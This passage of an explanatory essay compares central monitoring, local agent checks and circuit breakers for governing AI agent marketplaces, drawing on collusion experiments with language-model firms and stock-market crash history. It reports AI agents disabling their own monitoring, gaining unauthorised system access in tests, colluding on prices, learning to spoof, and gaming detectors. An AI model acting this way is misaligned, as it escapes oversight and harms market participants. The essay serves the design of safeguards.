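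The marketplace would have the same difficulty. If each of its 1,000 agents made 50 deals a day, and checking each deal took a person two minutes, the operator would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. If software sent only one deal in a thousand for human review, one reviewer could spend almost ten minutes on each of those 50 deals.

People still make the decisions with the widest effects. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Earlier in the year, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month so that staff could rebuild the system that managed them. People also judge disputed warnings, which makes someone accountable for the decision but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated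 warnings about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use for longer.

The laboratories' experience is useful evidence that automated monitoring can operate at scale. It is weaker evidence that the monitoring catches the problems that matter, because the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood, according to the AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026). A laboratory can also read its own agents' written reasoning, while a marketplace operator sees only what crosses its platform unless its terms require companies to share more. Reid and colleagues suggest such a requirement, because companies that profit from collusion have little reason to report it voluntarily.

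### When the monitor is down

A central monitor can be a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown disables the whole system. If it works 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 8.8 hours a year. During those hours, the operator must either let the agents trade unwatched or stop them all.

Suppose the marketplace's trade is worth $50 million a year to its participants, and the monitor prevents $10 million a year in fraud and other harm. If both are spread evenly over the year, it would be better to let the agents run for 8.8 hours without the monitor, which would allow about $10,000 of harm, than to stop trade for that time, which would cost about $50,000.

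But agents may behave worse when nobody is watching. Let G be the annual value of trade, H the annual harm that the monitor normally prevents, and m the factor by which that harm speeds up during an outage. Running unwatched is better only if

mH < G.

The length of the outage cancels out. In the example, stopping becomes the better choice once m exceeds 5. That could easily happen, because a dishonest agent that notices an outage has good reason to act before it ends. Agents may also cause the outage. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

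Stopping everything also has risks. If the market closes whenever the monitor fails, anyone who can disable the monitor can close the market. A sudden halt may leave buyers without goods they have paid for. Agents that all restart at once could overload the service, much as repeated requests overloaded GitHub. Halting agents that help run a power grid could itself cause a disaster.

The operator could instead allow small, reversible purchases during an outage and hold large payments until the monitor has checked them. Reid and colleagues propose a similar cooling-off period before transactions clear, to give companies time to intervene. Whether this is practical depends on how the downtime is distributed. Holding payments for two minutes would be enough if the 8.8 hours came as an 86-second outage every day, but a single long outage would make some buyers wait a whole working day.

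A backup monitor is the usual protection against an outage, but it helps much less if both monitors can fail from the same cause, such as a shared cloud provider or the same faulty update. If two monitors are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently, they are both down for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each monitor's downtime comes from causes that disable both, they are both down for about 53 minutes a year, a hundred times as long. A third monitor with the same weakness would hardly help. A registry or log that both monitors need can also become a single point of failure.

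The operator also has to decide what happens when the monitors disagree. Letting either one halt the market makes mistaken halts more frequent, while requiring both to agree means that a fault in one can prevent a necessary halt.

Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail together than copies of the same one. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents reached the internet because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on the test environment as a safeguard when it needed several layers, including explicit limits in the model's instructions, checks that the environment is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene immediately. In the marketplace, a spending limit built into each buying agent would still work if the central monitor went down.

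## The case for combining local checks with central enforcement

A spending limit inside a buying agent acts at once, but it covers only that agent's purchases. A central monitor is slower but can find a pattern across 1,000 agents. A mixed design combines local and central controls, as engineers have long done on power grids.

### Seconds and minutes on the power grid

A power grid has to supply as much electricity as its customers use at every moment. Any imbalance changes the frequency of the alternating current, which in North America should be 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid. Without a quick response, the fall could cause widespread blackouts.

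The quick response comes from governors, devices that work rather like cruise control in a car. Each measures the frequency at its own generator and raises output within seconds if the frequency is too low. NERC's *Primary Frequency Control* (2023), a guideline from the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, describes governors as automatic and "not driven by a centralized system".

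A setting called droop determines how strongly a governor reacts. It is the percentage change in frequency that would make the generator use its full capacity. If the frequency falls by Δf from its normal value f₀, and the droop is R, the share of its capacity that the generator adds is

(Δf / f₀) / R.

With a typical droop of 5%, a fall of 0.06 Hz gives (0.06/60)/0.05 = 0.02, so a 500-megawatt generator with capacity to spare adds 2% of its capacity, or 10 megawatts. Governors usually don't respond to very small deviations, which reduces the increase. If a governor doesn't respond to the first 0.036 Hz, the most that NERC recommends for the eastern and western grids, the generator adds only about 4 megawatts.

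Governors stop the fall, but they can't bring the frequency back to 60 Hz. A governor adds power only while the frequency is low, so the extra power would disappear if the frequency fully recovered. The grid settles slightly below 60 Hz. According to NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), losing 1,000 megawatts leaves the frequency about 0.05 Hz low on the large eastern grid and about 0.15 Hz low on the smaller Texas one.

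A central controller then returns the grid's frequency to its 60 Hz target, which usually takes 5 to 15 minutes. The controller compares supply with demand across its area and sends new instructions to power stations every two to six seconds. US regulators also set rules centrally, requiring new generators to have equipment that can respond to frequency changes.

A marketplace could divide the work in a similar way. Buying agents could stop purchasing as soon as a price jumped, and the operator could take a few minutes to find the cause and decide when trade should resume. The comparison is imperfect, though. Every generator can measure frequency, which reflects the state of the whole grid, while an agent's own deals may look normal during a price-fixing scheme. An agent told to maximise profit might also search for ways around its settings, which a governor doesn't do.

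### Four layers of defence

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose several kinds of safeguard for networks of agents, because the agents might get around any single one. They are concerned that a network may be able to do things that none of its agents can do alone. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinator turns the results into a financial report. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in such a network, and that people might not immediately recognise it.

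The proposal has four layers, the first of which is the design of the market. Agents would trade in a controlled environment with checks on everything that enters or leaves. Each would have an ID tied to a legal owner, and the market would use reputation, deposits and circuit breakers to limit the damage a bad agent could do. It would also charge agents for harms to others that reputation largely misses. For example, an agent might fill a shared database with near-copies of existing entries, which makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The market could charge a fee for each new entry, with higher fees for entries more similar to existing ones.

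Under baseline agent safety, an agent may join the network only if it can resist manipulation by other agents, run inside its own restricted environment, and stop when an authorised overseer tells it to.

Monitoring and oversight are meant to catch what the rules and entry requirements miss. Software tracks transactions as they happen and looks for groups of agents that are accumulating resources or forming unusually close connections. Trained people investigate and can intervene, and testers attack the market to find its weaknesses.

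Courts, insurers and governments could regulate agents from outside the market. Courts would need a way to assign liability for harm that many agents caused together, perhaps by treating the group as a single legal entity, as they do with a company. Insurers could charge riskier agents more or refuse to cover them, and governments could limit how much computing power one group of agents may accumulate.

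Tomašev and colleagues set the condition that the layers' failures must be largely uncorrelated. Suppose each of the four layers misses one harmful deal in five. If the misses are independent, only one harmful deal in 625 gets past all of them. If all four layers miss the same deals, one in five still gets through, the same as with a single layer.

A real system would fall somewhere between these extremes. In this design, the monitors rely on records that the market's own systems produce, so an agent with a false ID might get past several layers at once. No one has yet measured how closely the layers' failures would coincide. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the safeguards still need to be developed.

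*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) also proposes four layers, but for finance and divided by who runs them. Software beside each AI model can block an action within milliseconds. Each firm combines data from all its models. Regulators use their own AI agents to search anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors provide a further check. Warnings and records pass up to the regulators, who can send compulsory rule changes back down.

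Kurshan and colleagues use the example of spoofing, where a trader places orders it intends to cancel in order to mislead others about demand. In an earlier simulation, a trading agent told only to maximise profit learned to spoof. If one agent placed all the misleading orders, a detector beside it might catch it. If several of a firm's agents each placed a few, the firm would have to combine their data to find the pattern, and if the agents belonged to different firms, only the regulator could find it. In another simulation, researchers trained a trading model against a spoofing detector, and the model eventually had to trade honestly to avoid detection. Kurshan and colleagues explain where such detectors would fit, but they did not test the agent, firm and regulator layers together.

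### How Institutional AI enforces its rules

Bisconti and colleagues' Institutional AI design relied heavily on agents checking one another. Members of the same research group have since expanded its theory and tested a version in which a separate system enforces the rules. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that a capable agent may treat a written rule as optional when breaking it would help it reach its goal. They therefore propose changing the agent's surroundings so that obeying the rule is its best option, whether or not it is committed to the rule. They offer this as an answer to Google DeepMind's call for ways to govern whole networks of agents.

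Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, tested the approach on simulated firms that might collude. Their system starts with a public file of rules, the manifest, which stays fixed throughout a run. It lists the five states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined, suspended and credited) and every permitted move between them. A warning has no financial effect. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

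The manifest also lets firms recover from penalties. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two consecutive rounds of better conduct earn a firm a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level. Without these provisions, a fined firm might conclude that it had nothing to gain by changing.

A component called the Oracle turns market data into cases. It is an ordinary program, with no language model, and it checks for four signs of collusion:

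- firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time
- firms' outputs staying unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominating a product
- a firm concentrating on one product

When a measure crosses its threshold, the Oracle opens a case and attaches the evidence.

Instructions in the manifest then select the response, and a component called the Controller carries it out. The Controller first checks that the manifest allows this move from the firm's current state, so it can't impose a penalty the manifest doesn't provide for. During the experiment, it rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

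The system records each case, penalty and change of state in a permanent log, where it can add entries but can't alter old ones. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an outsider can check any penalty against the rules in force at the time. Before every round, each firm receives a notice with its status and penalties, advice on how to recover, and its rival's status.

### Two firms and two products

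The test used a Cournot market, a standard economic model where firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Two firms, each run by a language model, could make the same two products. In every round, each model received a record of recent prices, quantities and profits, along with its own notes from earlier rounds. The models could not message each other.

The experiment was designed to replicate an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, and figures from that study show why the firms might collude. If the firms together make Q units of a product, each unit sells for 100 − Q/2 dollars. One firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and its rival's costs are the reverse. If each firm maximises its own profit given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63,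 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round.

Suppose each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price rises to $70, and each firm earns $1,800. A firm could briefly earn $2,000 by also making 20 units of its rival's product, but if the rival did the same, both would earn only $1,400. Two firms that learn this from experience may therefore avoid making each other's product without agreeing to.

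Penalties are meant to make this arrangement unprofitable. Let Δπ be the extra profit from collusion in a round, S the loss from a penalty, and p the probability that collusion leads to one. Collusion stops being worthwhile if

pS ≥ Δπ.

In the example, Δπ is $356 and a 35% fine takes $630, so a colluding firm would need to face the fine in at least 56% of rounds. A 100% fine takes the whole $1,800, so 20% of rounds would be enough. These figures treat p as the probability of being fined in each round. If the Oracle took five rounds to detect collusion, the penalty would have to exceed five rounds of extra profit.

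Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, a notice in each model's instructions banned collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices, and warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored. The third used the manifest, the Oracle and the Controller. They tested each regime on six pairs of models: two copies of GPT-5 Mini, two of Grok-4 Fast, two of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the three possible mixed pairs. Each pair ran 15 times per regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

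They scored each run by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their levels under competition. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Concentration measures how far one firm dominates a product (the sum of the firms' squared market shares). In the example, concentration is 0.54 under competition and 1 when each firm has a product to itself, an excess of 86%. The two excesses determine the run's collusion tier.

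| Tier | Excess specialisation or concentration | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Neither above 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1, mild | Either above 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2, moderate | Above 25% or above 15% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3, strong | Above 75% or above 50% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4, severe | Above 150% or above 80% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

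A run could also count as strong or severe at somewhat lower values if both measures were high. The complete division of the market in the example would count as severe.

Enforcement reduced the number of severe runs from 45 to 5 and the mean tier from 3.1 to 1.8. The mean tier fell in all six configurations. If enforcement had no effect, all six would change in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The written ban gave no reliable improvement. The mean tier under the ban was 3.0, and for two copies of GPT-5 Mini the ban coincided with more collusion, as the mean tier rose from 2.9 to 3.6.

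### Who changed and who enforced

The firms changed their own conduct, as the models chose how much to make and the central system made some choices less profitable. The Controller set a firm's output directly only when it suspended that firm, which happened 12 times in 90 runs. The central system did not have to work out the best output for each firm, so it needed much less knowledge than Hayek's central planner. It still needed some, because the researchers based the Oracle's thresholds partly on the theoretical competitive outcome, which would be hard to calculate for a real market.

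However, a central system did three of the four jobs of oversight during the run by detecting, judging and punishing the collusion. The researchers had written the rules, and the fourth job, revising them, took place before the run. Neither firm checked, reported or punished the other. As tested, Institutional AI is therefore much closer to centralised monitoring than to the power grid, where local devices detect the problem and respond first. Testing whether peer checks add anything would require another regime in which firms could also report each other.

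The threat of punishment alone does not explain the results either. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it acted in 81 of the 90 runs. If the firms had responded to the penalties as the theory predicts, they should have needed fewer of them. In one run with GPT-5 Mini, a firm was losing 100% of its profit at round 25 and had not yet had a clean round, while its rival was in good standing.

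It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the fines, because firms under enforcement received an update on their own conduct and specific advice to diversify across products, while firms under the written ban received the same general notice every round. A regime with the updates but no fines would have separated the two effects.

Another problem with the advice is that diversifying directly lowers the measures that determine the tiers, so a firm could learn to satisfy the Oracle without competing much harder. In the example, a firm could hold 77% of a product and still be within the recovery limit, a concentration of 0.65, which the researchers' own scale would class as moderate collusion. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests that competition increased, but the fines may account for part of the fall.

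The tiers may also misclassify some runs as collusion. Two models that play badly could divide the market by accident. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) instead tests whether agents enforce the collusion, which is a more direct sign than market outcomes that they are sustaining it.

In a separate experiment, penalties also worked better than warnings. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) studied two language-model firms that set prices instead of quantities, using an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With the more collusive of two prompts, written warnings alone from a regulator lowered prices, but most runs stayed above the competitive level. When the regulator reduced the firms' payoffs, the index fell to 0.08. Adding another participant to the market lowered prices even more, so a central body may sometimes do better by changing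 the market than by punishing the firms in it.

Central authority can also make agents behave worse. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a simulated auction in which regulatory oversight reduced collusion but pressure from an authority figure increased it.

These experiments involve small, simple markets. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that theirs had only two firms, no contracts, and no way for firms to enter or leave. Their system also intervened early, with the first sanction taking effect around the fifth round on average. As *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out, interventions of this kind act on collusion while it is forming. Agents that have colluded profitably for months might be harder to change.

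### When the levels work against each other

Critics can argue that mixed designs inherit the faults of both approaches and add new ones. One such new fault can occur in power grids, where many power stations have a controller that keeps output at a set target. When a governor raises output to support a falling frequency, the station's controller may treat the increase as an error and reverse it. Both devices are working as designed, but the grid loses the extra power when it most needs it. NERC recommends adjusting the controller's target to allow for the governor's response.

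Something similar could happen in the marketplace. Suppose buying agents stop dealing with a seller they suspect of fraud, and the operator's software shows that seller to more buyers to keep sales steady. The operator would be undoing the agents' protection. To avoid this, its software would need data on why the agents stopped dealing with the seller, as well as how many did.

A combined system also keeps the weaknesses of both approaches. Agents can still game local checks, and a central enforcer can still fail or come under the control of those it is supposed to restrain. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their design needs some central enforcement, and that anyone who took control of it could disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons.

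The Oracle in the market experiment could rely on simple, numerical evidence. Many disputes between agents, such as whether research was good enough to pay for, require a judge that can interpret text, and Tomašev and colleagues expect that this judge would often be an AI model. The judge could then break the rules too. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a study of AI agents in governing roles, suggests that such failures may depend more on the institution around the model than on which model is used. If so, using a better model as the judge would not be enough.

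The designs also differ in how much agents should know. Institutional AI publishes its rules so that agents can regain good standing and outsiders can check the enforcer. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers for intervention secret, as Reid and colleagues advise for circuit breakers. A compromise would be to publish the rules and penalties but keep the thresholds secret. The market experiment came close to this. Its notices to firms described the kinds of conduct the system monitored and the penalties they faced, but the published examples include no thresholds.

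A layered design may also exist mainly on paper. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which proposes one for finance, warns that an institution can adopt the outward signs of governance "without the substance". Its design works only if agents' actions pass through a point where the system can control them, the collective harm can be measured, and the response arrives in time. The marketplace operator could meet these conditions for payments on its platform, but not for deals that agents make elsewhere.

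A mixed design may be safer than local checks or central enforcement alone, depending on the harm. If buying agents and the operator can each stop a fraud, one may succeed when the other fails, provided they don't miss the same cases. However, collusion among sellers may be detectable only in their combined data, in which case local checks provide no backup and the mixed design is only as reliable as its central enforcement.

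## Whether the response comes before the damage spreads

A price-fixing scheme does harm slowly, so it does little damage in the hour a central enforcer might take to find it. An error that agents copy from one another can do most of its damage in that time. Advocates of self-regulation argue that only agents already present can respond fast enough. Critics reply that a thousand quick responses to the same event may do more harm than the event, because each agent acts without knowing what the others are about to do.

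### A harmful practice that doubles every five minutes

Suppose one of the marketplace's 1,000 agents begins closing deals without checking that the other side has authority to make them. It closes more deals than its rivals, so other agents copy it, and the number of agents doing this doubles every 5 minutes. A response after 5 minutes has to deal with 2 agents, after 30 minutes with 64, and after 50 minutes with all 1,000.

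The last figure is slightly pessimistic, because agents increasingly meet others that have already picked up the practice. If growth slows in proportion to the share of agents still unaffected, only about half have it at 50 minutes, and 90% have it at 66 minutes. The figures barely change in the early period, when a response can still contain the problem (60 agents instead of 64 after half an hour). The doubling time is invented, but it isn't absurd, since cheating spread among agents within 27 minutes in a Google DeepMind experiment.

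A central monitor is likely to respond late. If the monitor raises an alarm at 50 agents, the practice takes 28 minutes to trigger it. A reviewer who then needs ten minutes to confirm the problem will find 200 agents involved. With a threshold of 10 agents, the reviewer would find 40, but the monitor would also raise more false alarms. A trading partner could act much sooner by refusing the first deal that comes without proof of authority.

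That advantage depends on the partner recognising what is wrong. In the AI Village, the agents that found the empty contact file were well placed to correct the error but did not.

### Why quick corrections can overshoot

Acting fast on old information creates a different problem. Let x be the amount by which traffic on a shared service exceeds its target. An agent reduces the excess at a rate proportional to what it measured τ minutes earlier:

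dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

Here k is the strength of the correction. The excess would shrink towards zero if there were no delay, but a delay can make traffic swing above and below the target, like the temperature of a room whose thermostat has a slow sensor.

Whether these swings die out depends on k and τ together. On the borderline between shrinking and growing, x swings steadily, like cos(ωt). Its rate of change is then −ω·sin(ωt), and the equation requires this to equal −k·cos(ωt − ωτ). The two sides match if ωτ = π/2, which turns the cosine into a sine, and ω = k. The borderline is therefore at kτ = π/2, and the deviation dies out only if

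kτ < π/2 ≈ 1.57.

If N agents measure the same excess and correct it in the same way, their corrections add up. The group then acts with strength Nk, and the condition becomes Nkτ < π/2, or about 1.57. With k = 0.05 per minute and a delay of one minute, Nkτ is only 0.05 for a single agent but 5 for a hundred agents, which is above the limit.

Suppose traffic has been 100 requests a second above target when the correction begins. A single agent would remove about 96% of the excess within an hour. A hundred agents would push traffic to 450 below target in little more than a minute, then to nearly 1,700 above it before the end of the third minute. Real traffic can't swing without limit, so the swings would eventually stop growing, but they would continue.

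| Agents correcting together | What happens to the deviation |
|---|---|
| Up to 7 | It shrinks smoothly |
| 8 to 31 | It overshoots, but the swings die out |
| 32 or more | The swings grow |

Testing one agent would not reveal any of this. The hundred agents could avoid the problem by cutting their delay below 19 seconds, or by each correcting a hundredth as strongly, but the second remedy requires knowing how many agents are responding. Governors on a power grid also react together to a single signal, and their droop settings limit how strongly each one reacts.

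A central controller faces the same limit. The longer its delay, the weaker its response must be, and with a delay of ten minutes it has to keep its strength below about 0.16 per minute. Its advantage is that it can choose one strength for the whole network. The calculation doesn't apply to agents that check only their own deals. If 100 agents each refuse a different bad invoice, their responses don't combine into a larger one.

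### Errors and corrections travel by the same links

How quickly an error spreads depends partly on how many links each agent has. Bisconti and colleagues point out that densely connected networks coordinate quickly but also spread errors quickly, while sparse connections slow errors but make them harder to correct. They suggest measuring the time an error takes to reach half the agents, which is between 45 and 50 minutes in the doubling example.

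How fast an error spreads depends heavily on how the agents are linked. Suppose 1,000 agents are linked in a ring, and an agent with an error passes it to both neighbours after five minutes. After 50 minutes only 21 agents have it, and it takes almost 21 hours to reach half of them. If each agent is instead linked to ten others scattered across the network, the error can reach 101 agents in ten minutes and as many as 911 in fifteen.

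The ring slows corrections as well as errors. If a warning starts where the error started, half an hour later, and travels at the same speed, it reaches every agent half an hour after the error did. Adding links would speed up both equally. To protect agents that the error has not yet reached, the warning has to travel faster or take another route, such as a message from a central body to every agent at once.

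As a compromise, Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a market into sub-markets and passing requests between them through a slow, monitored gateway. Agents can then coordinate closely within their own group. If the 1,000 agents formed 20 groups of 50, the practice in the example would take about 28 minutes to spread through its first group, and the gateway could keep it from spreading further. However, the gateway also slows legitimate business between groups, and it would need to recognise the practice to stop it.

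### From slowing one agent to halting them all

A circuit breaker can act without identifying the cause of a problem. Tomašev and colleagues would trigger one when, for example, the number of transactions between agents rises suddenly or one group takes an unusual share of a resource. The mildest response raises the cost of transactions or limits the number of requests, either for particular agents or for one part of the market. The strongest response pauses all non-essential activity. Tomašev and colleagues would let automated overseers stop agents, because humans may be too slow, and would require a procedure for restarting safely if the alarm was false.

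Slowing agents down can be almost as useful as stopping them, because it can give a human reviewer who would otherwise arrive too late time to act. Suppose a breaker reacts to the spreading practice after ten minutes, when 4 agents have it, and limits traffic so that the number doubles every ten minutes instead of every five. After 50 minutes, 64 agents have the practice instead of all 1,000.

Milder responses can be used more readily because they cost less when they are mistaken. If the marketplace's trade is worth $50 million a year, halting everything for an hour costs about $5,700, while halting one average agent for an hour costs less than $6. An operator can therefore tolerate far more false alarms from a breaker that stops a single agent. This assumes that the other agents can manage without the one that stopped, which is reasonable for one buyer among hundreds but not for an agent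 that processes everyone's payments.

### Five seconds in May 2010

US stock markets have for years relied on circuit breakers to restrain automated traders. On 6 May 2010, major share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), examines the crash.

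Their account begins with a mutual fund company that used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold the contracts in 20 minutes, while the company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them on, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. In four minutes these traders exchanged nearly 140,000 contracts. At 9% of volume, the program would have to sell about 12,600 more because of that trading alone. Later, in 14 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko,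 Kyle and colleagues (2010) conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise. The timing is consistent with the pause having caused the recovery, though one event can't prove it. The selling program kept running for about five more minutes while prices rose, so the return of buyers seems to have mattered more than an end to the selling. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of this kind, followed by a coordinated reopening.

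The pause complicates the argument that a central response is too slow. The exchange acted for the whole market in that contract without waiting for a person to decide. Most of the delay in central monitoring comes from gathering data and waiting for human review, and an automatic rule based on a simple measurement can avoid much of it.

Trading in individual shares went much worse. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell had automatic pauses, which stopped their trading when prices moved too far so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Each pause was sensible for the firm using it, but the firms were reacting to the same fall in prices, so many withdrew together and orders to sell found hardly any buyers. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, because the only remaining quotes were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. The exchanges later cancelled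 the most extreme trades, more than 20,000 in all.

The CFTC and SEC staffs concluded that one firm's withdrawal might have little effect on the market, but many firms withdrawing at once could cause a crisis. The five-second pause did not prevent this, because it applied only to the futures contract. Shares kept falling on other exchanges after the futures price had begun to recover.

### More than a thousand halts in August 2015

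Regulators responded by creating automatic halts for individual securities. *Testimony on Regulatory Reforms to Improve Equity Market Structure* (Luparello, 2016) described the version in force in 2015, which required each security to trade within a price band. If the best offer fell to the bottom of the band, or the best bid rose to the top, and stayed there for 15 seconds, trading in that security stopped for five minutes.

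Heavy selling in Asia spread to the United States on 24 August 2015 and severely tested the rule. The rule triggered 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are funds that hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 such funds had at least one halt.

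A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because dealers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this, they need reliable share prices and the ability to trade both the fund and the shares. That morning they often had neither. The New York Stock Exchange opened trading partly by hand on volatile days, and an SEC research note, *Equity Market Volatility*, found that by 9:35, five minutes after the usual opening time, it had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. The shares were trading elsewhere, but dealers had less price information. Halts in individual shares removed more prices, and halts in the funds stopped dealers from closing the gap between a fund's price and the value of its holdings. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said in a speech covered by Markets Media's *SEC Eyes LULD* that a fund trades in an orderly way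 only if dealers can reliably value what it holds.

Some funds fell far below the value of the shares they held. When they resumed trading, their prices swung and again triggered the rule, which halts trading to stop prices from collapsing. In some cases this happened within a minute, according to the ICI, the fund industry's trade association. Luparello told the Senate that most of the halts in these products were repeats and happened while prices were recovering.

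The halts did not cause all of this. A fund that tracked the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, although all of Nasdaq's shares had opened on time. Trading volume in many securities was also four to eight times higher than usual. Luparello credited the halts with helping to prevent trades like the one-penny trades of 2010. They protected individual securities reasonably well, but worked badly for funds, whose prices depend on hundreds of other securities.

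The market also had a central circuit breaker, which would have paused all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index fell by 7%. It didn't trigger because the official index showed a fall of only 5.2%. Trading on the main exchanges had opened slowly as a precaution, and the index used Friday's closing price for companies whose shares had not yet opened there. The largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8%, and the SEC research note put the fall in the current value of that fund's shares at 8%.

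The failure may have been lucky. The fund reached its lowest price by 9:35 and had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40. A 15-minute pause would have lasted until at least 9:45 and might have delayed a recovery already under way. A central breaker that acts too late can miss the fall and then stop the rebound.

### Stopping separately and restarting together

The eventual remedy kept the individual halts but changed how they ended. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading in a security after ten minutes, even if its main exchange had not reopened it. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), an SEC order, made them wait until the main exchange had set a reopening price, and barred them from trading without a new price band. The aim, according to a Federal Register notice of October 2017, was "centralizing the reopening process".

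This created a possible single point of failure, so the order included an exception. If a technical fault prevents the main exchange from reopening a security, the other exchanges can resume trading after at least ten minutes, at first with price bands three times as wide as usual.

An agent marketplace has good reason to copy this division. An agent can safely stop on its own if it can recognise the harm from its own deals and if stopping does little harm to others. Refusing a deal that lacks proof of authority meets both conditions. A mistaken refusal loses one sale, while waiting half an hour for the operator could let the practice reach 64 agents. The same holds for spending limits and ignoring a suspicious message.

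Agents need to coordinate when many of them react to the same signal, or when others depend on what they withdraw. If every buying agent stops purchasing printers because the price has jumped by a fifth, honest sellers lose all their orders at once and may cut their prices so far that all the buyers return together. A short, automatic halt by the operator would be just as fast as the agents' own reactions, and would let everyone resume trading at the same time and with the same reference price. No agent could arrange that alone, because each controls only its own readiness to trade.

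Collusion also needs a coordinated response, but not a fast one. If twelve printer sellers have kept prices high for a month, another hour of investigation adds about 0.1% to the harm, and a wrongful suspension could easily do more harm than the delay.

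## What a central monitor and the agents can each see

An extra hour of investigation helps only if the operator can get the evidence it needs. In an agent network, that evidence is spread across the agents and the central monitor.

### Lending agents that pass every check

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, by researchers at the bank Santander, describes a harm that local checks miss. They simulated 200 agents deciding on loan applications from two groups of people. The groups are equally creditworthy, but people in one group have thin credit files, with little borrowing history, so the agents' estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. Each agent marks applicants down for uncertainty:

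score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

Here λ is the agent's caution, and the agent approves anyone whose score reaches its threshold. The uncertainty is 0.30 for an ordinary file and 0.65 for a thin one. With λ at 0.3, roughly where the simulation starts, an applicant with an ordinary file loses 0.09 from their score and one with a thin file loses about 0.20. At λ = 1, the losses would be 0.30 and 0.65.

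The local check tests whether an agent gives the same decision to any two applicants with the same score. Every agent applies one threshold to everyone, so it always passes. The check can't reveal that people with thin files get lower scores. The agents also all adjust their caution in response to the same data on loan losses. Over the simulation, the gap in approval rates between applicants with ordinary files and those with thin files grew from 5 to 41 percentage points.

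The researchers then added a central monitor that measured the gap across all 200 agents and restricted some of them whenever the gap exceeded 5 points. This held the gap at 5.2 points. Monitoring was unrealistically easy in the simulation because the monitor received the exact gap without delay, while a real lender may have unreliable data on who belongs to which group. The researchers don't present the simulation as an estimate of what happens in real lending.

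The example is also weaker evidence for central monitoring than it appears. Each agent's own decisions are unfair, so an agent could find the problem by comparing its approval rates for the two groups. The centre's advantage is that it has more cases. Suppose an agent has judged 50 applicants from each group and approved about half. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 10 points between the groups, so a gap of 5 points would be almost no evidence of unfairness. If the 200 agents together had judged 10,000 applicants from each group, chance would typically produce a difference of only 0.7 points, and a gap of 5 would stand out. A single agent could have detected the gap by the time it reached 41 points, but only if someone had told it to compare the groups.

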